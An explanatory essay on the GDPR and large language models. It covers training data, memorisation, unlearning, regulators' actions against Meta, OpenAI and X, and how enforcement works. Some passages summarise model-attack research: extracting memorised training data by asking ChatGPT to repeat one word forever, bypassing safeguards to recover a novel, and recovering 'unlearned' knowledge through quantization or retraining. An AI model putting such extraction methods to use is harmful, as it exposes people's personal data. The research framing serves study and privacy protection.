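The courts that judged SyRI and hessenDATA could ask what each system was for and whose data it used. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly answer either question, because it can't foresee everything customers will do with the model and may train it on text about hundreds of millions of people who have never dealt with the developer.

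### Where the GDPR and these models clash

Developers get much of their training text by web scraping, or using software to copy large numbers of web pages. Someone who complained about her landlord on a forum in 2014 probably doesn't know that a developer has copied her post. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from elsewhere, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A developer that can't tell who wrote a post will want to use this exception, but according to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it may do so only if it fully meets the conditions.

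Purpose limitation is also awkward to apply, because a model first used to write poems may later be used to screen job applicants. The EDPB tells regulators to expect details such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether the developer plans to sell it, but doesn't demand a complete list of uses. This is workable, but a purpose like "a chatbot that assists users" rules out very few uses.

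A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It can learn some passages of its training text word for word, even though it isn't a collection of documents. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 such passages, some with personal contact details. One of their methods was to ask the chatbot to repeat a single word forever.

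Later models still memorise some of their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues recovered about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 96 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4 percent from GPT-4.1. A famous novel is an extreme case because the web contains so many copies of it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, found that models memorise a passage more readily the more often it appears in the training data. A minister's biography is therefore more likely to be memorised than a single forum post.

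For people who rarely appear in the training data, the problem is instead inaccuracy. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, found that models answer questions less accurately when few training documents cover the subject. A chatbot asked about an obscure person may invent an answer. A false statement about a named person is still personal data, so the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to it.

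If a person wants their information corrected or erased, the developer has no separate record to change. A bank can delete a row from a database, but a fact in a language model may depend on millions of parameters that also serve other purposes.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a large language model contains no personal data, because it stores fragments of words and the relations between them, but no information about individuals. On this view, people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but they cannot demand that the developer correct or erase anything in the model.

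The EDPB disagreed in December 2024, after the Irish regulator asked for a common position. It held that parameters can retain personal data even though they look nothing like the original text, so regulators must assess each model separately. A model built to give out personal data, for instance by imitating one person's voice, can never be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident.

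This is a demanding test. Suppose a developer trains a model on posts by 20 million people, and an attacker can recover the phone number of one in every 100,000. The model exposes 200 people, so it isn't anonymous. But the Opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and regulators may disagree about a model that exposes only two people.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from a model, so they can be more lenient with a model that only a company's employees can access than with one that anyone can download. The developer has to document how it chose its sources, filtered personal data and tested the model against attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that attack. If regulators can't confirm that the measures worked, they may find that the developer has breached the accountability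 principle.

The measures the EDPB recommends include differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model. Google used it for VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, and detected no memorisation. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from some five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee also applies to each passage of text rather than each person, so it protects someone who appears on a thousand pages less well than someone who appears on one.

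A developer of a large chatbot should therefore assume that the GDPR applies to the model itself. The Munich Regional Court gave developers another reason in November 2025, when it ruled in a copyright case that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies inside those models. The ruling counts against the technical premise of Hamburg's argument, although it doesn't interpret the GDPR.

### A chatbot trained on public posts

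Developers can't realistically ask everyone on the web for consent, so they rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB accepts this if they pass a three-step test. For example, a social network that wanted to use legitimate interest to train a chatbot on the public posts of its 20 million adult users in the EU would have to pass this test.

The network must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to answer users' questions would qualify, and the EDPB gives almost the same example. Building "future AI products" would be too vague and speculative.

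The training must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. If the chatbot performs as well after training on two billion posts as on ten billion, the network doesn't need the other eight billion. The network may also be able to replace names and email addresses with invented ones. Only the network can make these comparisons, and each one may require an expensive training run, so a regulator will find it hard to dispute the network's conclusion.

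Finally, the network's interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. Much depends on what they could reasonably expect. A sentence in the privacy policy isn't enough by itself to make them expect AI training. The network gets no credit for precautions that the GDPR requires anyway. It could go further by emailing every user, waiting two months before training, accepting objections without asking for reasons and leaving out groups that discuss illness. With all these safeguards the network would probably pass this test, but it shouldn't pass if users learn of the training only afterwards.

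The test works less well for people who don't use the network. If a man posts publicly about his sister's cancer and she has no account, she gets no email and may never hear of the objection form. Her diagnosis is also sensitive data. The Opinion expressly leaves aside the special rules for such data, so it doesn't answer the hardest question, which is whether a model may be trained on her diagnosis.

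A company that scraped the same posts from outside would have a weaker case because it has no relationship with the users and no way to email them. The EDPB suggests that such companies avoid sites that refuse scraping or are particularly sensitive, and that they keep a list of people who don't want their data collected, though people can join the list only if they have heard of the company.

### Meta in Cologne

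Meta's plans for Facebook and Instagram closely resembled this example. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause them after pressure from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main regulator in the EU. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), by the time Meta resumed in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection forms and added measures to remove identifying details and filter outputs.

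A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, still asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta planned to start. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not achieve its aim as well by less intrusive means. Meta would use only public posts that search engines could also find, without users' names or addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. The court thought the prohibition on using sensitive details about other people took effect only once the person concerned asked Meta to leave the data out.

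The court's reasoning on necessity is troubling because it treats a weakness of the technology as a reason to permit it. The court accepted that training needs huge amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise. Its reasoning on sensitive data has a respectable precedent in *GC and Others* (2019), where the Court of Justice allowed search engines to wait for a request before dealing with sensitive data, since they can't check the whole web in advance. But a search engine can remove a link within minutes, whereas Meta can't easily remove a diagnosis from a trained model. The sister in the example would therefore have to object before training begins, to a use she doesn't know about.

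The ruling ended only the urgent proceedings, in which the judges made a summary assessment and did not refer questions to the Court of Justice. It allowed the training to begin, but it is weak authority for saying that the training was lawful.

### If the training was unlawful

The EDPB also considered what happens to a model that was trained unlawfully, which depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who uses it.

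| State of the model | Who uses it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Still contains personal data | The company that trained it | Regulators decide case by case; the unlawful training counts against the company if it relies on legitimate interest again |
| Still contains personal data | Another company | It must check the source of the data and whether a regulator or court has found a breach |
| Truly anonymous | Either | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, but it does apply to new personal data from users |

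Regulators can fine the company that broke the law, make it delete some or all of the training data or, if proportionate, make it delete the model. The risk of losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros should deter developers more than most fines. But regulators might hesitate to order deletion, because they must consider how many customers depend on the model and whether retraining would be enough.

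A business that buys access to a model has a vague duty to check how the model was trained. A hairdresser who uses a chatbot to answer customers can't audit its training data. The EDPB expects less checking where the risks are lower, so a hospital would have to do more than a hairdresser. The rule for anonymous models follows from the GDPR's scope, but it means a developer could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep the commercial benefit unless a regulator intervenes.

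### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from Italy and restored it about a month later with a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that these changes affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

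In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also objected that OpenAI had informed users poorly, had no age checks and had not reported a data breach to it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed on ten grounds.

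The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 after examining only one of them. OpenAI had set up an Irish company during the investigation, and the DPC recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment in February 2024. The court held that the case should then have gone to Ireland, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The court published its full reasons in May without saying whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) treats the outcome as evidence of a structural weakness in enforcement.

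The 2023 order changed ChatGPT within weeks, but the fine did not resolve any questions about training. As of March 2026, no other European regulator had issued a decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Garante did act against smaller companies: it fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025 and banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from processing Italians' data.

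### False statements about real people

noyb brought two complaints against OpenAI about accuracy. Its April 2024 complaint in Austria concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It could block it, but only by blocking everything else about him too.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison, but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI had since added web search to ChatGPT, which no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model.

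Neither complaint had produced a decision by March 2026, if the Cross-Border Data Forum is right that no regulator except Italy's had ruled on ChatGPT. OpenAI warns users that its chatbot makes mistakes, but the regulators' joint ChatGPT taskforce said in its 2024 report that such warnings don't satisfy the accuracy principle. The taskforce is surely right in Holmen's case, because a neighbour who reads that he killed his children may not check the claim, however prominent the warning.

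### Grok and AI agents

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the country's High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (DPC, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). The proceedings closed the following month, after X made the suspension permanent (The Record, *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*).

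X's undertaking left the legal question open. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had used public posts lawfully and transparently to train Grok. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another in February 2026, after people had apparently used Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent. Neither inquiry appears to have ended.

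AI agents, which act for a user in other programs, create a new source of training data. Suppose a woman emails a friend about her depression, and he has connected an agent to his inbox. The agent's provider can then read her message even though she never agreed to this. The friend may fall under the GDPR's exemption for household activities, but the provider doesn't.

In November 2026, X suspended training on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that training models on private messages accessed through agents or similar tools "is not compliant with the GDPR". Several technology companies had planned to do this, and the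 DPC obtained commitments that they would not. Several companies also promised not to train on sensitive data.

This is the clearest limit any regulator has set on training data for these models, and it fits the legitimate interest test well, since people don't expect a stranger's AI to learn from their emails. But the limit depends on promises by companies the statement doesn't name, so the woman can't find out whether her friend's provider made one. The statement also covers only training, so an agent could still pass her message to another service while carrying out a task.

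Regulators are issuing more guidance. *Caught in the web* (Slaughter and May, 2026) reports that the French regulator published advice on AI agents in July 2026 and that the Dutch regulator published advice on generative AI. Ireland's DPC expects more cases about agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

### What correction and erasure can mean

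The simplest remedy is an output filter, which blocks certain answers after the model has produced them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal. A filter works immediately, but it blocks true statements as well as false ones and affects everyone with the same name. It offers no protection once a developer has published the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

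Web search can help with accuracy, because a chatbot that finds a correct page may repeat what it says instead of guessing. Searching doesn't change the model, so errors may return when search is off.

Retraining a model without a person's data reliably removes the information, provided the developer finds every copy. But if training takes three months and 1,000 people ask for erasure each month, another 3,000 requests will arrive before the new model is ready. A developer could instead collect the requests and honour them in its next model. People would then wait much longer than the GDPR's one-month deadline, and the old model might stay in use.

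Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. A common method trains it further to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(keep) − λ × *L*(forget)

*L* measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts. To reduce the total, the model must keep predicting ordinary texts well while getting worse at predicting the texts it should forget. The number λ sets how strongly it should forget them. If λ is too low, the information remains, and if it is too high, the model may become worse at everything else.

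Experiments suggest that unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models trained to forget while staying useful kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When they were compressed by storing each parameter in four bits, the figure rose to 83 percent. People routinely compress models this way to run them on cheaper computers, so regulators should count compression among the means "reasonably likely to be used".

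Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried another attack in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that the retraining had not included. On those, the models recovered 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, is more encouraging. After unlearning, they trained a partly reset copy of the model to imitate its behaviour, so that the copy didn't pick up knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. In their tests, this resisted attacks about as well as retraining from scratch, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. That is far too much computation for one person's request but might suit a yearly batch of requests.

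In April 2026, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* cited technical problems as one reason against an unconditional right to object to AI training. If someone objects before training, the developer only has to filter out their data, but a later objection raises all the problems of erasing data from a trained model.

### Adaptation or tolerance

Regulators mostly believe that the GDPR's existing principles can adapt to these models, and have some good evidence for this. Meta revised its plans, OpenAI let people opt out, and several companies gave up training on private messages. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which the DPC reviews products before launch. This is the best time to intervene, because a company can still leave data out of a model it hasn't trained yet.

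On another view, regulators now permit in practice what the GDPR's text seems to forbid. Sensitive data are the clearest example, because under *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the prohibition on processing such data. The EDPB's July draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is less strict. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), incidental collection of sensitive data isn't automatically unlawful if the developer can show concrete safeguards before, during and after training.

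Those safeguards are useful, but no exception in Article 9 allows companies to process sensitive data by accident, even if they are careful. The proposed amendment to Article 9 would add roughly that exception, which suggests that many legislators don't think the current law contains it.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) makes a similar criticism from the developers' side. According to the draft guidelines, a developer may not know what it has collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but the requirements don't always take this into account. The campaign group EPIC wants the guidelines to go further. The two criticisms are compatible, because a rule that developers can't fully follow burdens the honest ones and protects people less than intended.

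The evidence supports the view that data protection law can be adapted to govern what happens before training and what a chatbot shows its users. Regulators can make developers exclude sources, inform people, accept objections and block harmful answers. The critics are closer to the truth about rights over a trained model. Holmen can get a sentence suppressed, but no regulator can currently assure him that the model no longer contains it. The proposed GDPR article on legitimate interest for AI, if adopted, would make developers' legal position more secure but wouldn't solve this problem. It would be more honest to give people a right to immediate, effective suppression and to removal from the next model by a fixed deadline than to keep promising erasure that developers can't carry out.

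### Harms outside data protection

The GDPR covers only the processing of personal data. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the harm comes from bad advice rather than wrong data about the patient. Wrong personal data isn't the source of the harm either when someone uses a model to write malicious software or a thousand fake news articles about an invented disease. The GDPR also doesn't protect companies or, in general, the dead, so a widow couldn't rely on it if a chatbot falsely called her late husband a murderer. It doesn't address job losses, the use of artists' work without payment or the market power of a few developers.

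The EDPB tells regulators applying the legitimate interest test to consider whether people could misuse a model for fraud, disinformation or manipulation. This can be a reason to demand safeguards from a developer that trained on personal data. But the test wouldn't apply to a developer that used only anonymous data, even if its model were just as useful to fraudsters. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't depend on personal data, so they can apply to both developers.

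## How the rights are enforced

An Austrian customer applied online for an electricity contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the company confirmed his application and rejected it about a minute later, with no human involved. The credit agency KSV1870 had given him a low score. He was in almost the same position as OQ, but by the time he complained, the Court of Justice had ruled that such a score can be an automated decision. His case shows how well the rights work once the law is fairly clear.

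### A complaint inside one country

People usually begin by asking the company for their data, and many get no further. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) analysed 121 access requests connected with noyb's cases since 2018. Of these, 16.5 percent received a satisfactory reply, 53.7 percent received an incomplete one, and almost 30 percent received none. The sample is skewed towards poor replies, because a company that answers properly is less likely to end up in a noyb case. But noyb can also send several reminders, which most people would not do.

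Someone who gets no proper answer can complain free of charge to the supervisory authority where she lives, works or thinks the breach took place. If the authority does not tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing, she can go to court. Austria's authority has six months to decide, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). noyb complained on the electricity customer's behalf in August 2024.

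The case log in noyb's *C088 KSV 1870, Unsere Wasserkraft* records that in November the authority forwarded the companies' statements and asked for his reply. noyb had objected in *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870* that KSV1870 and its clients seemed to pass responsibility for reviewing individual cases to each other, much as SCHUFA and the banks had done.

The authority decided in his favour in September 2025. It forbade KSV1870 to score him for automated decisions without his consent and told both companies to explain themselves, according to noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025). The decision took 13 months, about twice the official limit, but it gave him most of what he wanted. The ban covers only his data, so the next person KSV1870 scores this way may also have to complain, unless the agency changes its practice or the authority opens a wider investigation.

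### When the company is in another country

If the supplier had been based in Ireland, the Austrian authority could not have decided alone. In cross-border cases, the "one-stop shop" puts a single lead authority in charge, namely the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The customer still complains at home, but the lead authority investigates. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out the steps, for which the GDPR has these time limits:

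| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and draft decision | Lead authority | None |
| Objections to the draft | Other authorities concerned | Four weeks |
| Objections to a revised draft | Other authorities concerned | Two weeks |
| Binding decision, if they still disagree | EDPB | One month, or two for complex cases, plus two weeks if it cannot reach a two-thirds majority |
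| Final decision after the EDPB's ruling | Lead authority, or the home authority if it rejects the complaint | One month |

The investigation is the only step without a time limit, and it tends to take longest. In urgent cases, an authority can impose measures within its own territory for up to three months.

One of noyb's first cases went through almost every step. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb complained that Facebook forced its users to consent to the use of their data. Ireland's regulator, the DPC, produced a draft decision in 2021, and several other authorities objected. In December 2022 the EDPB ruled that Meta had no valid legal ground for using the data for advertising, and that the DPC should also have investigated sensitive data. The DPC sued the EDPB over the second point and lost in January 2025, so that part of the investigation was still outstanding more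 than six years after the complaint. Meta's own case against the EDPB was still pending when the EDPB published its report in May 2026.

Authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and issued 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop. For the second year in a row, the EDPB did not have to settle any disputes, which it interprets as growing consensus, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. It could also mean that authorities object less because they know how long a dispute can last.

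### Orders and fines

An authority can order a company to answer a request, change how it processes data, erase data or stop processing them. It can also issue warnings and reprimands, and it can impose a fine in addition to these measures or instead of them. An order usually helps someone like OQ more than a fine does, because the fine goes to the state.

The maximum fine for breaching people's rights, including those in Article 22, is €20 million or 4 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million.

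A company that fails to carry out an impact assessment faces a lower maximum fine of €10 million or 2 percent of turnover. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that the maximum is based on the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a large group can't lower it by moving risky processing into a small subsidiary. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum, because they must be proportionate to the breach.

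### What the figures show

National authorities imposed €1.16 billion in fines in 2025, according to the country figures in the EDPB's report, though the report's text gives €1.15 billion. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026) gives about €1.2 billion for a slightly different period. Ireland and France account for 88 percent of the EDPB's total. The French share probably includes a €325 million fine on Google over cookies and advertising in Gmail, which fall mainly under separate rules on electronic communications.

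Most cases end without a fine. Using the EDPB's data for 2018 to 2023, noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* puts the average share at 1.3 percent. The differences between countries are large:

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total in 2025 | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | 0.26% |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | 0.10% |
| Poland | 32 | €15.3 million | 0.18% |
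| Greece | 24 | €1.6 million | 2.65% |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | 6.84% |

The share of cases ending in a fine is a poor measure of how strict a regulator is, because fines vary so much in size. Slovakia's averaged about €865 and Ireland's about €133 million. The share also depends on what each authority counts as a case, and many complaints are unfounded or end in a settlement. But a company can reasonably infer from these figures that any one complaint is unlikely to lead to a fine.

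Even large fines can go unpaid for years. By September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Under Irish law, a court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and an appeal can delay this for years, so a company with an unpaid fine isn't necessarily defying the regulator.

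That month the DPC fined Google €403 million over its use of location data (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) traces the case to complaints from 2018. Simple cases can take almost as long. noyb complained in January 2019 that YouTube had not properly answered an access request, and in August 2025 the Austrian authority ordered YouTube to do so.

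In 2023 noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* reported that 470 complaints had waited more than 18 months for a decision. At the end of 2025 noyb had 460 pending cases of all ages. noyb often targets the largest companies, so ordinary complaints may well move faster. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is falling behind with those too. According to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*, it received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, and concluded 11,734.

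None of these totals shows how many cases concerned automated decisions. Regulators' public rulings suggest that fines over such decisions are uncommon and modest. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 because it would not explain why its software had rejected a credit card application, and Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for a similar failure.

Italy's €5 million fine on the delivery company Foodinho in 2024 ranks 71st among the 3,059 fines in Enforcement Tracker, a database maintained by the law firm CMS. CMS warns that published fines only partly reflect what authorities do. The database must omit many fines, because it goes back to 2018 and the EDPB's figures add up to more than 2,100 in 2025 alone. So some fines for automated decisions may never have become public.

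### Foodinho

Foodinho delivers food in Italy for the Spanish platform Glovo. Its software rated riders, and the ratings affected who could choose the best shifts. In 2021 Italy's regulator, the Garante, found that the company had not told riders how the system worked and did too little to ensure that the ratings were accurate and fair. Riders also had no procedure for getting a human to intervene in an algorithm's decision, according to Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023). The Garante fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to correct these faults. A court in Milan annulled the fine, but Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in 2023.

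In 2022 a Foodinho rider died in a road accident during a delivery, and the platform then deactivated his account. The Garante opened a second investigation on its own initiative and carried out inspections in December 2022 and in February, March and July 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024). According to Centro Diritti Umani, suspended riders received an automatic message and had no chance to explain themselves or contest the decision. ID Tech reports in *Finding GDPR violations, Italian regulator preemptively prohibits firm's use of facial recognition* that Foodinho had also sent riders' locations to other companies, even when the riders were off duty.

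The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024, or about €143 for each of its 35,000 riders. It banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identities. It also required measures against discriminatory use of customer ratings, as Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports.

Both decisions cite Article 22(3), which covers human intervention and the right to contest a decision, so the first fine evidently did not secure these rights. The second fine was still small for Foodinho's parent group, Delivery Hero, which acquired Glovo in 2022 and has a turnover of roughly €10 billion a year. If the maximum fine was based on the whole group's turnover, it was about €400 million, and Foodinho paid 1.25 percent of that.

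The Garante did well not to wait for the riders to prove how the software worked. Its inspectors could demand access to databases that riders would never see. Other regulators could use the evidence the inspectors gathered. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* called on unions in countries such as Spain, Romania and Croatia to build on the decision without repeating the investigation.

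### Clearview AI

The American company Clearview AI says it has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet. Its customers can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities have fined Clearview about €100 million in total, and several have banned it from using Europeans' data.

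Clearview mostly didn't contest these decisions and didn't pay the fines, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that Italians' data remained on its servers despite an order to delete it. A member of the Italian authority was working with American officials just to notify the company of its €20 million fine.

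Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop does not apply and each authority must enforce its own decision. It has no known assets there to seize, and American courts generally don't enforce other countries' penalties.

Clearview appealed only in the United Kingdom. The regulator, the ICO, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, and Clearview argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. The first tribunal agreed with Clearview, but the Upper Tribunal sided with the ICO in October 2025. Clearview received permission to appeal again that December, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

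In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. Clearview's executives could face prison if they travelled to Europe. Prosecutors would first have to accept the complaint (The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025).

Regulators can reach Clearview's customers more easily than Clearview itself. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police for using the software. That deters European police forces, but a customer in another country can still identify a Swede from a photo. Borrowers are less likely to have this problem, since most lenders that operate in the EU have offices or money there. The problem is greater with companies that scrape the web from abroad, including AI developers with no European office.

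### Damages and group actions

People can also sue a company directly, whether or not they complain to a regulator. Lawsuits usually cost more than complaints. They avoid the one-stop shop but are not always faster. Max Schrems sued Meta in 2014 to get all of his data, and in December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court ordered Meta to provide it, after the case had been to the Court of Justice twice.

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for both financial and other harm. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), case C-300/21, a man demanded €1,000 from Austria's postal company, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political preferences. He was offended by the party it had linked him to, although the company had not passed the estimate on. The Court of Justice held that claimants must show that a breach of the GDPR harmed them, but that the harm does not have to be serious.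 National courts decide the amount of compensation.

A well-founded fear of what might happen to one's data can also count as harm, as Reed Smith's *Access denied* explains, but the sums awarded are often small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of his data. A rejected borrower could claim more if she had to take out a more expensive loan. On €10,000, an interest rate of 9 percent instead of 6 would cost her about €300 more in the first year. But she would have to prove that the breach caused the refusal, which is easier if the agency used a false debt than if it failed to explain an accurate score.

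Few people will sue over €100, but an organisation that represents 100,000 of them has a claim worth €10 million. noyb has been able to bring such claims since 2024 and chose another Austrian credit agency, CRIF, as its first target. More than 2,400 people donated their records, which contained over 28,000 scores. For most people, CRIF's score depends on little more than address, age and sex. In noyb's first evaluation, men scored significantly worse than women, and people in cities scored worse than people in the countryside.

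noyb has since brought the case, according to *Noyb launches class action over CRIF's scoring system in Austria*. It could achieve something that the KSV1870 complaint did not, because a judgment could cover a large group of people instead of one customer. The donated records also let noyb compare people. However, noyb's sample consists of volunteers, and people with bad scores may have been keener to take part.

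Some estimates of what group actions could achieve are less convincing. noyb calculated that damages of €500 for each of Meta's 400 million users in Europe would total €200 billion. Under the *Österreichische Post* ruling, noyb would need to show that the users had suffered harm, and many of them may not have.

Unions have a further advantage because they can combine data protection law with labour and discrimination law. In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled for Italian unions against the delivery company Deliveroo. The court found the company's algorithm discriminatory because it lowered a rider's ranking for missing a booked shift, even if the rider was ill or on strike. Uber drivers have pooled their access requests to challenge the company's labour practices (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

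### New deadlines from 2027

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with Regulation 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules to the GDPR. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. But it covers only complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, and it excludes purely domestic cases, as Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* points out.

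The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. If it takes on a complaint in June 2027, the draft should be ready by September 2028, or September 2029 at the latest. The draft in the Facebook case took about three years.

Authorities will also apply the same criteria for accepting complaints and give complainants a right to be heard. They can close a case early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object. This would suit someone who only wants her data, but it could let a company settle each complaint and continue the same practice with everyone else.

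noyb welcomes some of the new rights but expects the complicated procedure to cause more confusion. The regulation also leaves the largest delays in collecting money untouched, because these arise in national courts after the regulator has decided. It would not have helped the Austrian electricity customer either, since his case was domestic.

### Why enforcement is weak

Regulators often blame a lack of money, and some clearly have too little. Austria's authority announced in September 2025 that budget cuts would force it to restrict its work. Germany spends about twice as much per resident on its authorities as Austria does, according to noyb. More staff could also reduce the DPC's backlog.

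But noyb doubts that money is the main problem. Europe's authorities had a combined budget of more than €330 million in 2022. noyb spent less than €1.3 million in 2025, yet it attributes almost 40 percent of all fines imposed from 2018 to 2023 to its own cases. This comparison overstates noyb's efficiency, because writing a complaint costs far less than investigating one and defending the decision in court, and because a few very large fines dominate the total. Still, many of the largest cases began with a small organisation rather than a regulator.

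Companies can also influence who regulates them by choosing where to put their European headquarters. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *2023 DPA report* found that 87 percent of cross-border complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concerned the same eight technology companies. The DPC had concluded 83 percent of such complaints through "amicable resolution". A company's choice of country can also undo a fine, as it did for OpenAI in Italy.

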